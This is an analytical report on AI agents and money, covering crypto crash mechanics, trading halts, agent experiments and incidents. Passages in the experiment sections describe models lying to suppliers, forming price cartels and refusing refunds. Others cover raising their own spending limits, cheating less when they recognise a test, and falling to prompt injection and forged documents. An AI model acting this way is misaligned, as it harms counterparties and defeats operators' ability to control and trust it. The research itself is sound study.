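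Lending services behaved similarly. On Aave, smart contracts let anyone liquidate a risky loan by repaying it and taking the collateral at a discount. *Signals and Spoils* (2026) counts 258 liquidations on Ethereum that day involving Aave's price feed for ether. The feed updates once an hour or whenever the price moves by half a percent, and it updated 122 times that day.

The $19 billion figure measures the size of the positions, which was several times the money customers had put up. The exchange Independent Reserve points out that the figure may also be too low. Researchers cannot check this because Binance, the largest exchange, no longer publishes records of individual liquidations. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) therefore had to infer forced selling from other market data. It compared seven crypto cascades since 2022 and found that the early-warning signals differed from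 one to the next. This means an agent trained to recognise the signals before one crash could easily miss those before another.

*Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) describes the chain reaction as subcritical, meaning each liquidation sets off fewer than one more on average. Such a chain dies out on its own but can still do a lot of harm. If every dollar of forced selling caused another 80 cents, an initial $1 billion would grow to a total of $5 billion. The measurement uses data from October 2025 alone because the detailed records it needs begin in May of that year.

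### A dollar coin at 65 cents

Ethena's stablecoin, USDe, fell to 65 cents on Binance that evening but stayed close to a dollar on Curve, the automated exchange where holders had sold TerraUSD in 2022. Armani (2025) says in *Dune Digest 032* that the fall lasted about 90 minutes and attributes it to a shortage of buyers on Binance and faults in its platform.

Many customers had posted USDe as collateral, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange. Someone with $10,000 of USDe backing a position could therefore have it valued at $6,500 and lose the position, while the coins were still worth nearly $10,000 elsewhere. Traders could have closed the gap by buying on Binance and selling on Curve, but FTI Consulting reports that exchange screens froze and some traders could not move money between platforms. As in 2010, two prices that should have matched diverged because the traders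 who usually keep them aligned could not act.

Binance denies that USDe caused the crash. Its *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* puts the wider market's low at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and USDe's severe fall after 21:36. This order of events is good evidence for the denial and fits the timing of the burst on Hyperliquid, but it does not excuse the valuation rule, which caused additional liquidations. According to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), Binance also said that some smaller tokens fell so far because sell orders were matched with buy orders that customers had placed years earlier and left open, an effect also seen with the penny bids of 2010.

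Bloomberg Government's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports that Binance acknowledged "technical issues" and paid about $283 million to users of USDe and two other tokens, then promised another $300 million to customers who had suffered forced liquidations. The first payment covered only a 40-minute window, according to CoinGape's *Binance to Compensate Users After Ethena’s USDe Depeg During Crypto Market Crash*. Customers got this money because a rich company had made the error and wanted to keep their business, whereas a smart contract that valued collateral the same way would have had nobody behind it to pay them.

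The liquidation software followed fixed rules, without any judgement by an AI model. An AI agent might have noticed that USDe cost 65 cents in one place and a dollar in another and refused to treat the lower price as real, but it would have had to do so within seconds.

### What trading halts achieve

A circuit breaker stops trading programs at every firm at once, which no firm's own kill switch can do. The most encouraging example is the five-second pause in E-mini futures trading in 2010. CME credits the pause with giving traders time to enter new orders, and prices began to recover almost immediately. But CME designed the safeguard, so its assessment is not independent, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the pause. The pause also stopped all E-mini trading because the contract traded on a single exchange, which is true of few markets.

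US regulators later extended halts to individual shares, and on August 24, 2015, these halts disrupted the pricing of funds that held the shares. Prices fell steeply at the opening after Asian markets fell overnight, and the SEC counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Many of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and are themselves traded like shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price near the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other. With some of the shares halted, they could neither value the basket nor trade it, so many cut back their trading, and some funds fell far more than the shares they held.

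The wider record of single-stock halts is mixed. An SEC staff study compared the price bands that US exchanges introduced in 2013 with the simpler halts they replaced and found no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. Pauses became rarer in the most heavily traded securities and more common in the rest. Hautsch and Horvath's *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* found that pauses on the NASDAQ exchange tend to interrupt a price trend and help traders settle on a new price, but that prices swing more and trading costs more afterwards.

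The market-wide circuit breaker had its main test in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and they did so on March 9, 12, 16 and 18. On the first three days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. It finished 12% down on March 16, but never reached the 13% fall that triggers the next halt. A review by the exchanges concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had calmed trading. The halts did no obvious harm, but the decline continued until the Federal Reserve announced much larger support on March 23.

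### The rush to sell before a halt

China's experience with circuit breakers was much worse. Its new circuit breaker took effect on January 4, 2016, the first trading day of the year, and closed the market that afternoon. On January 7, the market hit the first limit about 13 minutes after opening. It reopened after a 15-minute pause, hit the second limit within a couple of minutes and closed for the day. The regulator suspended the breaker that night.

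| | First halt | Second halt | Market closes for the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13% fall, 15 minutes | 20% fall |
| China, January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | None | 7% fall |

The regulator's spokesman blamed a magnet effect, in which people sell sooner because a halt is approaching. When the market is down 5%, someone who needs cash by the evening might prefer to wait for a better price. But if a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, they do better to sell now. Their sale brings the limit closer and gives other holders a stronger reason to sell, much as each withdrawal in a bank run gives other depositors a stronger reason to withdraw.

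Researchers disagree on how common the effect is. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share price could not move more than 7% in a day. Prices rose faster as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence that they fell faster near the lower limit was weak. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts an auction lasting a few minutes. The American exchanges' review did not find a significant magnet effect in March 2020. But Hautsch and Horvath found that traders on NASDAQ behave differently when they expect a pause.

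The length of the expected halt may explain much of this. A trader loses far less by being caught in a five-minute auction than by being caught overnight. In China, the triggers for the pause and the closure were also only two percentage points apart, and 5% falls had been fairly common the previous summer. These studies cover different countries and decades, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that short halts with widely spaced triggers work better.

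AI agents could strengthen the magnet effect. An agent can continuously track how close the market is to a published limit and sell in the last second before a halt. If thousands of agents did this, a market that was down 5% might fall to 7% before buyers had time to respond. Keeping the limit secret would make the halt harder to predict, but it could prompt holders to leave early, as the threat of an unannounced suspension does.

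### Stopping a payment rail

A 15-minute halt in share trading puts sellers at risk of getting a worse price, but a payment halt of the same length may make people miss a train or a rent deadline. If payments stop from Friday evening to Monday, the halt can delay the wages of people who own no tokens. The harm can also spread, because a late payment can leave the recipient unable to pay someone else, whereas a trader can usually catch up when the market reopens.

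One way to limit this harm is to halt only some kinds of transaction. An issuer could pause large redemptions and swaps between coins while allowing small transfers to recipients that the payer has used before. Most payments for wages and groceries would still go through. The cap on small transfers would have to apply to each operator, not each wallet, which is hard to enforce on a blockchain where accounts have no names attached. Small transfers would also be of little use if shops no longer trusted the coin.

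How long a trading pause should last depends on who has to act during it. The five-second pause in 2010 gave trading programs enough time to enter new orders, but it was too short for a person to read a news story. An agent running on a large AI model may need several seconds to answer, and an operator deciding whether to override it will need minutes. A pause long enough for people would be very long relative to the speed at which an agent economy operates.

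It may be impossible to halt trading in a coin everywhere at once. When USDe fell, Binance could have stopped trading on its own exchange but not on Curve, and no authority could have stopped both. Sellers shut out of one place go to another, as USDC's holders did when redemption closed for a weekend. The issuer comes closest to being able to stop all trading, if its contract lets it block all transfers. A network's operators can also sometimes halt the whole blockchain, as Terra's did after six days. Chitra notes that Hyperliquid could respond to earlier manipulation because a small group controls parts of it. He thinks such emergency action would have been nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange.

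Exchanges and lending contracts could all be set to pause whenever a shared price feed shows a dollar stablecoin below, say, 90 cents. If that feed had copied Binance's price, a fault on one platform would have frozen USDe around the world. A feed that used the median price from several large markets would probably have stayed near a dollar. Whoever controlled the feed could also stop everyone's payments by entering a false price.

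## Experiments that give AI agents money to manage

Researchers have let AI agents run shops, advise on a bank's payments and trade with each other, mostly with simulated money. In these experiments, agents have invented a rival supplier's quote, agreed on prices with a competitor and accepted a forged document as real. The software behind the crashes of 2010 and 2025 followed fixed rules and could not have done any of these things.

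### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems, has run more than 60 models through *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can from one vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts.

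In the newest result, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, ranked a surprisingly low twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, the model recognised that it was in a simulation and recalled details from the paper that describes it. It treated a supplier's closure as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices and bargained weakly. The model's suspicion may explain its caution, but there was no comparison run in which it believed the business was real.

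Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) tested three models in September, with six runs each, and compared them with earlier models. The last column below covers behaviour in both these runs and the "arena", a version of Vending-Bench in which several agents compete at one location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
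| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected cartels |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices |

OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-6 models with GPT-6.2 versions, and Opus 5.5 is the successor to Opus 5. Small differences in the table mean little, because results vary widely from run to run. Opus 5's average has a margin of about $2,100 either way on the leaderboard, so five runs are too few to tell whether it is better than the older Opus 4.7, which averaged $10,937.

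The improvement over a longer period is too large to be chance. In February 2026, Futurism reported an average of just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at just under $5,500. By September the top score had nearly doubled, but it was still far below the $63,000 or so that the designers estimated a good strategy could make in a year.

Early models were unreliable even on the original, simpler version of the test, which Petersson (2025) introduced in *Vending-Bench*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, both long superseded, made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where a model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them. The best current models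 work at a steady rate through the whole year.

### False quotes and price cartels

As agents became better at earning money, some earned part of it dishonestly. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. In another run, it lowered each price it had actually paid by about 21% and presented the results as a former distributor's price list.

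A spending limit cannot catch this, because the agent spends less than it would have if it had been honest. The supplier bears the loss, and the operator may not find out until the supplier complains. To prevent the deception, the operator has to read the agent's messages or have other software compare the agent's claims with its records.

Competition between agents produced a different kind of misconduct. In an arena game from July 2026, each agent bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle (TechCrunch, cited in Reece, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

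The arithmetic shows why both steps paid. Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day. At $2.15 each machine sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents, or $19.50 a day. If one drops its price by a cent and every customer switches to it, it makes 64 cents on 90 bottles, or $57.60, and the others make nothing. TechFeed puts the final balances at about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. (The trade site Vending Times, in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but that is its average from runs without competitors.)

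Newer models do not always behave better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less than its predecessors, and it found no deception. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models, which had deceived others and sought power in the simulation. Opus 5 then joined cartels in every arena game it played, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. An operator who updates to a new model therefore can't assume that it will behave like the old one.

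Honesty does not seem to prevent an agent from making money, because GPT-6 Astra earned the most and did not lie. The instructions may partly explain other models' misconduct. An agent told that only its bank balance matters has no stated reason to treat suppliers fairly, and a real shop would probably give it one. But many operators will want an agent that maximises profit, so the test is still reasonably realistic.

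### Claudius in the newsroom

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude model, which they named Claudius, in charge of a small office shop with real goods and customers. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat service.

In late 2025 Anthropic lent Claudius to The Wall Street Journal for three weeks. Claudius started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 on a purchase without approval, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the outcome in an article that To Vima republished.

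The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One told Claudius that charging for goods broke a nonexistent company rule, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

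The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added a supervisor, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius and Seymour refused discounts and special requests. A reporter then produced forged documents in which the board suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour, who eventually accepted the suspension, and everything was free again.

A person presumably approved the PlayStation purchase, because a PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit. More seriously, the limit restricted what Claudius could spend but not what it could give away. An agent that sets all its prices to zero can lose its entire stock without making any payments. An operator who gives an agent control of prices, refunds or credit also needs to cap those.

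These results are worse than an ordinary shop would produce, because the journalists were trying to break the system and, as the head of Anthropic's testing team told Stern, the model had fewer safeguards than the versions the public uses. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its working memory filled up. That is possible, but Petersson's earlier simulations showed no clear link between full memory and failure.

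### An AI manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment in the company's offices, where Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded from San Francisco to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Anthropic credits much of this to procedures. Claudius had to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Its inventory system showed what it had paid for each item, and it could collect a customer's money before placing an order. These measures are easy to add and would work with almost any agent. But Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same months, and its staff were getting tired of asking for discounts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the procedures.

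The AI supervisor, Seymour, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the full price of an item. Seymour refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

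Anthropic's explanation is that both agents shared the same weaknesses because they ran on the same model. Letting one copy of a model approve another's payments carries this risk.

One proposed contract shows how a mistake can get past both agents. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. If onions had risen to a dollar, the shop would have owed $140. Neither agent noticed that a 1958 US law bans futures contracts on onions, and another employee stopped the deal. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone.

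Claudius had no payment system of its own in this phase because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. The results are therefore evidence about an agent's judgement under supervision, but they do not show how much money it would have lost if it could have paid suppliers directly.

In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claudius ran on Sonnet 3.7 and the shop lost money. Anthropic attributes the shop's sharpest loss to a craze for tungsten cubes, which began when an employee asked for one as a joke. Claudius bought many metal cubes and quoted prices without checking costs, so it sold many of them for less than it had paid. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a cube, and gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, Claudius announced that it would end discounts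 but brought them back within days.

Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

The agent also made things up. For a time it told customers to pay into a nonexistent account on Venmo, a US payment app. Over two days it described a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist, claimed to have signed a contract in person and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver goods. Anthropic does not know what caused this episode.

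The false account is the most worrying of these for payments. On Venmo, a payment to a made-up name might fail, but on a blockchain, tokens can be sent to an address that nobody controls and are then lost. Software can prevent this by filling in payment details from a fixed record, so that the model never has to write them. Newer models have replaced Sonnet 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5 and are less likely to invent an account number, but a fixed record is so easy to add that there is no good reason to rely on that improvement.

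### Managing a bank's cash

A bank's cash manager works with much larger sums but makes fewer kinds of decisions. In a real-time gross settlement system, banks pay each other one transaction at a time, using money available at that moment. The manager must decide whether to pay at once and risk running short later in the day, or wait and delay customers' payments.

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in the Bank for International Settlements working paper *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested how ChatGPT's reasoning model would manage a bank's cash. They gave the model written scenarios and asked what the bank should do. The scenarios tested whether it would keep a buffer against a sudden shortage, which payments it would prioritize when cash was limited, and how it would balance payment speed against the amount of cash used.

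Suppose a bank has $10 million available and several routine $1 million payments waiting to go out, and it may have to make an urgent $10 million payment within the hour. If it sends even one routine payment, it can't make the urgent one in full until more money comes in. A prudent manager weighs the harm of an hour's delay to routine customers against the chance and harm of missing the urgent payment.

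The model had no special training in payments, but its recommendations closely followed prudent practice. It kept money in reserve while limiting delays. Aldasoro and Desai conclude that general-purpose models could automate routine cash management with suitable safeguards. They are more careful in the later version in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, where they call the scenarios "stylized" and ask whether AI can assist with the work.

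The caution is justified because the model gave advice but moved no money, and nobody tried to mislead it. OpenAI has since released successors that would probably reason at least as well about such short problems. More importantly, a test of one bank's decisions cannot show what happens when banks depend on each other's payments. Suppose two banks owe each other $5 million, and each has an agent that waits for the other's money to protect its own reserve. Neither bank pays, although each agent's decision is prudent. This deadlock would matter most if many banks used the same model.

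### Agents buying from agents

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which 100 AI agents acted for customers and 300 acted for businesses. Each customer's agent looked for a business such as a restaurant, exchanged messages with several, compared their offers and paid one. The researchers then compared the value customers received with the best possible result.

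The strongest models came close to that best result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to find good options among many. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, and replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as large an advantage as offering better quality.

This bias gives sellers a reason to spend money on fast replies and very little reason to improve what they sell. It could also help a dishonest seller who replies before any honest one does. An operator could remove much of the problem with ordinary software that collects offers for a minute and shows them to the agent together in random order. That would not help if the agent looked at only one offer, so the operator would also need to test how the agent compares them.

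The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, all now superseded. The customers and businesses were artificial, and no business could build up the kind of reputation over months that partly restrains bad sellers in real markets.

### Whether AI traders follow the crowd

In one careful experiment, AI traders followed each other less than people do, although economists worry that AI traders will all sell at once. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory studies of herding, using language models in place of people. Each trader in these studies receives a private hint about an asset's value, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell.

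An example shows what counts as herding. Suppose an asset is worth either $1 or nothing, with equal chances, and each private hint is right 70% of the time. Two traders buy, which suggests that both had good hints. The chance that the asset is worth $1 is now

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%,

so the price rises to about 84 cents. A third trader has a bad hint, which cancels one of the good ones and leaves a 70% chance. To this trader the asset is worth 70 cents, so the right decision is to sell at 84. Someone who buys because the others did is herding, and pays 14 cents too much.

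People in such experiments sometimes make this mistake. The AI models relied mainly on their private hints and made more rational choices. Hansen and Lee infer that wider use of AI advice might lead to fewer price bubbles. They also found that models instructed to maximise profit would herd when following others was the profitable choice.

The traders in the experiment acted differently from one another because each relied on its own information. This is reassuring about one cause of herding, but agents that run the same model on the same news feed have no private information to rely on, so they can still all sell at once. The models did herd when following the crowd was profitable, as it can be in a run on a stablecoin.

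In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents could not talk to each other, but they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Small, seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected how high the prices went. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the Vending-Bench cartels show that some much newer models also collude, at least when they can exchange emails.

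Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar pattern in financial markets. Their traders were simple learning programs, not language models, and were not instructed to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively against each other, and earned more than they would have under competition. In some conditions, this was because each program punished rivals that traded more aggressively. In others, all the programs had learned from bad early results to trade too cautiously.

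Competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, but these programs never made one, and their operators might not know that the prices were too high. A spending limit would not prevent the overpricing. To detect it, an outside regulator or the marketplace itself would have to compare prices with costs, as the researchers did.

### Payments under manipulation

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants text in material an agent reads to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. How often these attacks work varies greatly between models. In *Magentic Marketplace*, some businesses used prompt injection to attract customers' agents. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the manipulative businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack. Gemini 2.5 Flash was generally resistant, but the strongest attacks had some effect.

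*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that had tools such as email and a simulated bank account. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best agents of the time, and in 8% when separate software screened incoming text for attacks. These rates cover other harmful actions as well as payments. The models tested are more than two years old, so the rates are not reliable estimates for current ones.

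Even a low success rate can be expensive if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that resists a message once will often resist it again, but an attacker can vary the message or send it to thousands of different agents. The amount that one successful attempt can take therefore matters more to an operator than the success rate.

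Spending limits have to be set where the agent cannot change them. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (*I-HITL*, 2026) tested a commercial agent wallet and found that nine of ten frontier models raised their own spending limit in at least one run.

### Small sums and recognised tests

The sums in these experiments are too small to attract professional criminals. Claudius lost about the price of a laptop in its worst month, and the people who tricked it wanted free snacks. Andon Labs had installed seven real vending machines by August 2025, all in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The customers there understood AI unusually well and could complain to a colleague if something went wrong. Andon Labs has since opened a public shop in San Francisco with an AI manager, and Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*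 (2026) relays a report that the shop is losing money fast. Outside the laboratory, thieves have stolen from agents that hold larger sums.

Most of the tests are also short. A simulated year in Vending-Bench takes a few thousand messages, and each cash-management scenario is a single decision. An agent that makes payments for a real business for several years will meet rare events, such as a bank failure on a weekend, that a short run is unlikely to include. If a serious error happens once in 1,000 runs, there is a 99.4% chance that it won't happen in six runs. Researchers can simulate rare events, but only the ones they think of.

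Longer runs would not solve the problem that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the older Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the task involved code, not money.

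In its own tests, Anthropic also found that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema (2026), who cites these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, criticises the company for offering little estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

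The direction of the bias matters to anyone using the results. A model that cheats less when it recognises a test will behave worse with real money than it did in the test. Fable 5.2's year with the vending machine may have had the opposite bias, because a model that suspects every supplier of being fake could well trade more boldly with real ones. Researchers could check by comparing an agent's simulated decisions with its records from a real account, under a spending limit that the operator can afford to lose.

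## Incidents with AI agents that held real money

Agents with real wallets have lost much larger sums than any of these experiments put at risk. The causes included a crashed chat session and a hacked control panel. Tests of an agent's judgement usually leave out problems like these.

| Case | What the AI could do | Reported loss | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Trade and pay as it liked from a wallet that started with $50,000 | Tokens with a quoted value of up to $450,000 | No tokens, apparently, but trading fees refilled the wallet |
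| AIXBT, March 2025 | Send funds from a wallet for model portfolios | About 55 ether, or $100,000 | Nothing reported |
| Alibaba's ROME, described in December 2025 | Run code on the company's training servers | Computing time, with no published sum | Not applicable |
| Binance, October 2026 | Work inside the company as an internal tool | $6.34 billion, in a theft that also used many other means | About $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted |

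An operator cannot work out from these cases how likely a loss is, because nobody has counted the agents that did no harm. Ten public losses would mean a rate of 1% if 1,000 agents had wallets, but 0.001% if a million did. The record of failures is also patchy. A company that loses $500 through an agent's mistake has little reason to disclose it. The entry on AIXBT in AI Incident Database's *RXBT*, part of a public collection of AI failures, is based on one report and describes the theft as alleged.

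### Lobstar Wilde's forgotten tokens

*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the agent's developer, pashpashpash, is the fullest account of an agent's own error. The developer ran the agent on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model work continuously and use other programs. For some weeks the agent could read and write but had no money and couldn't talk to anyone else. Then the developer gave it a wallet with $50,000, a Twitter account, access to trading services and permission to do whatever it wanted.

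Strangers soon created a token named after the agent and sent the agent 5% of the supply. The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and gave it to people who begged for money online.

The session crashed because a tool call's name was longer than 200 characters. OpenClaw normally prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before it compresses old messages, but a crash skips that step. The developer started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent relearned its habit of giving tokens away, but it did not learn that it already owned 52 million of them.

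When someone asked for about $320 to treat a sick uncle, the agent bought roughly $300 of tokens. It checked its balance only after the purchase, assumed it had just bought all 52 million tokens there, and sent them.

BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) instead attributes the gift to a decimal error in which the agent confused 52,439 tokens with 52.4 million. Either mistake would produce a gift about 1,000 times too large. The developer's explanation is more convincing, because a decimal error would have produced an amount equal to the agent's entire balance only by coincidence.

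A person or a more careful model might have noticed that $300 seemed too little to buy a twentieth of all the tokens in existence. Ordinary software could have prevented the error without that judgement, by recording how many tokens each purchase brought in and letting the agent give away only that number.

A spending limit would have stopped this gift only if it covered every token in the wallet. Circle's transfer limit counts only dollar and euro tokens, so by itself it would not have blocked the transfer. Setting a dollar limit on an obscure token is also difficult, because the software needs a price for the token, and that price may be unreliable.

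### From $450,000 to $40,000

BlockEden.xyz reports that the tokens had a quoted value of $250,000 to $450,000 but sold for about $40,000 because there were too few buyers.

A gap this large is normal for a thinly traded token. Many small tokens trade through automated pools that hold some of the token and some other currency. A common type of pool sets its price so that the two quantities, multiplied together, stay constant. Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $100,000, which makes the price one cent. Someone who owns another 50 million tokens has $500,000 on paper. If they sell all 50 million to the pool, it will hold 60 million tokens, and the dollars left in it must be

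(10 million × $100,000) / 60 million ≈ $16,667.

The seller gets the other $83,333, a sixth of the tokens' paper value, and the price falls by 97%. No seller can take out more than the $100,000 the pool started with, however many tokens they sell.

"Lost $450,000" also overstates the harm to the developer, who had not paid for the tokens that the agent gave away. Other people who held the token would have borne much of the loss when the recipient sold. Whoever created the token had arranged for the agent's wallet to receive trading fees, and news of the mistake set off heavy trading. By the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000, six times what the developer had put in.

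Publicity was therefore worth more to this agent than competence, which is a reason to be cautious about any dramatic story from a project with a token attached. That doesn't mean the developer invented the error, and the post gives a specific technical cause that reflects poorly on its author. But one reader commented that the episode looked like another playbook for cryptocurrency scams, and somebody could stage a similar accident.

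### Tokens launched around an agent

Someone else issued the token that carried Lobstar Wilde's name. Someone else also created the token linked to Truth Terminal, the chatbot that made such tokens popular. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, gave Truth Terminal a social media account, where it wrote about an invented religion based on an old internet joke. In October 2024 an anonymous person created a token called GOAT on the same theme. Truth Terminal promoted GOAT to its followers, and within weeks the token's quoted value reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

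Humans did most of the work in this case, although people often describe it as an AI that made a fortune. A person created the token, other people chose to buy it, and exchanges run by people listed it, while the agent advertised it. The agent's posts still helped move far more money than any payment agent has spent. A limit on an agent's own payments would not stop it from persuading other people to buy.

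Some services, such as Virtuals Protocol, now let people launch an agent together with a token that represents it. AIXBT was launched there, and anyone who holds enough of its token can use its market analysis. Other services let anyone, including an agent with a wallet, create a token in minutes. The blockchain records which wallet created the token, but not whether the idea came from the agent, its operator or a stranger who messaged the agent.

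Trading fees encourage people to launch tokens even if the tokens won't last. If a service pays the creator 1% of trading volume, $10 million of trading earns them $100,000, even if the price is zero a week later. The creator needs a burst of attention, which an eccentric AI agent is good at attracting.

The last price is also a poor guide to whether an agent's token has kept any value. A token with a billion units and a last price of one cent has a quoted value of $10 million, but if its pool contains $20,000, its holders together can take out at most $20,000. A useful survey of these tokens would measure what holders could get by selling and exclude trades that promoters make with themselves.

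### Who gave AIXBT the order

AIXBT is an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. According to the AI Incident Database, an attacker got into its control dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC on March 18, 2025, and queued two false instructions to transfer money. The agent then transferred about 55 ether from what the project called a simulation wallet. The project used this wallet to build model portfolios, but the ether in it was real.

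The developer of the crypto bot AIXBT, known as 0rxbt, said that its loss of $100,000 worth of ETH was "not a result of agent manipulation" and that someone had gained access to the dashboard. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes this statement but suggests that the attacker coaxed the agent through a series of social media posts. According to *Hacker Steals 55 ETH by Exploiting AI Crypto Bot Dashboard*, many people suspected this at first because an agent platform called Simulacrum AI had publicly described the transfer as a tip.

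The developer's statement deserves more weight than outside guesses because the developer could see the system's records. But the developer also had a reason to say the AI was sound, because AIXBT's token depended on the AI's reputation. The token fell by more than 21% that day, which hurt holders whose money had never been in the stolen wallet. When the article appeared, nobody had published a detailed technical analysis.

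If the developer is right, this case differs from prompt injection because the false instructions came through the channel the operator would use. A model trained to ignore strangers would still have obeyed them. Useful protections would have been controls outside the dashboard, such as a short list of approved recipients or a spending cap that nobody could change from the same login. The wallet existed to test portfolios, so it had little need to pay strangers.

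The developer moved the project to new servers, replaced its keys, closed the dashboard for repairs and reported the thief's addresses to exchanges. Exchanges can refuse deposits from those addresses, which makes the stolen ether harder to turn into dollars but does not return it to the owner.

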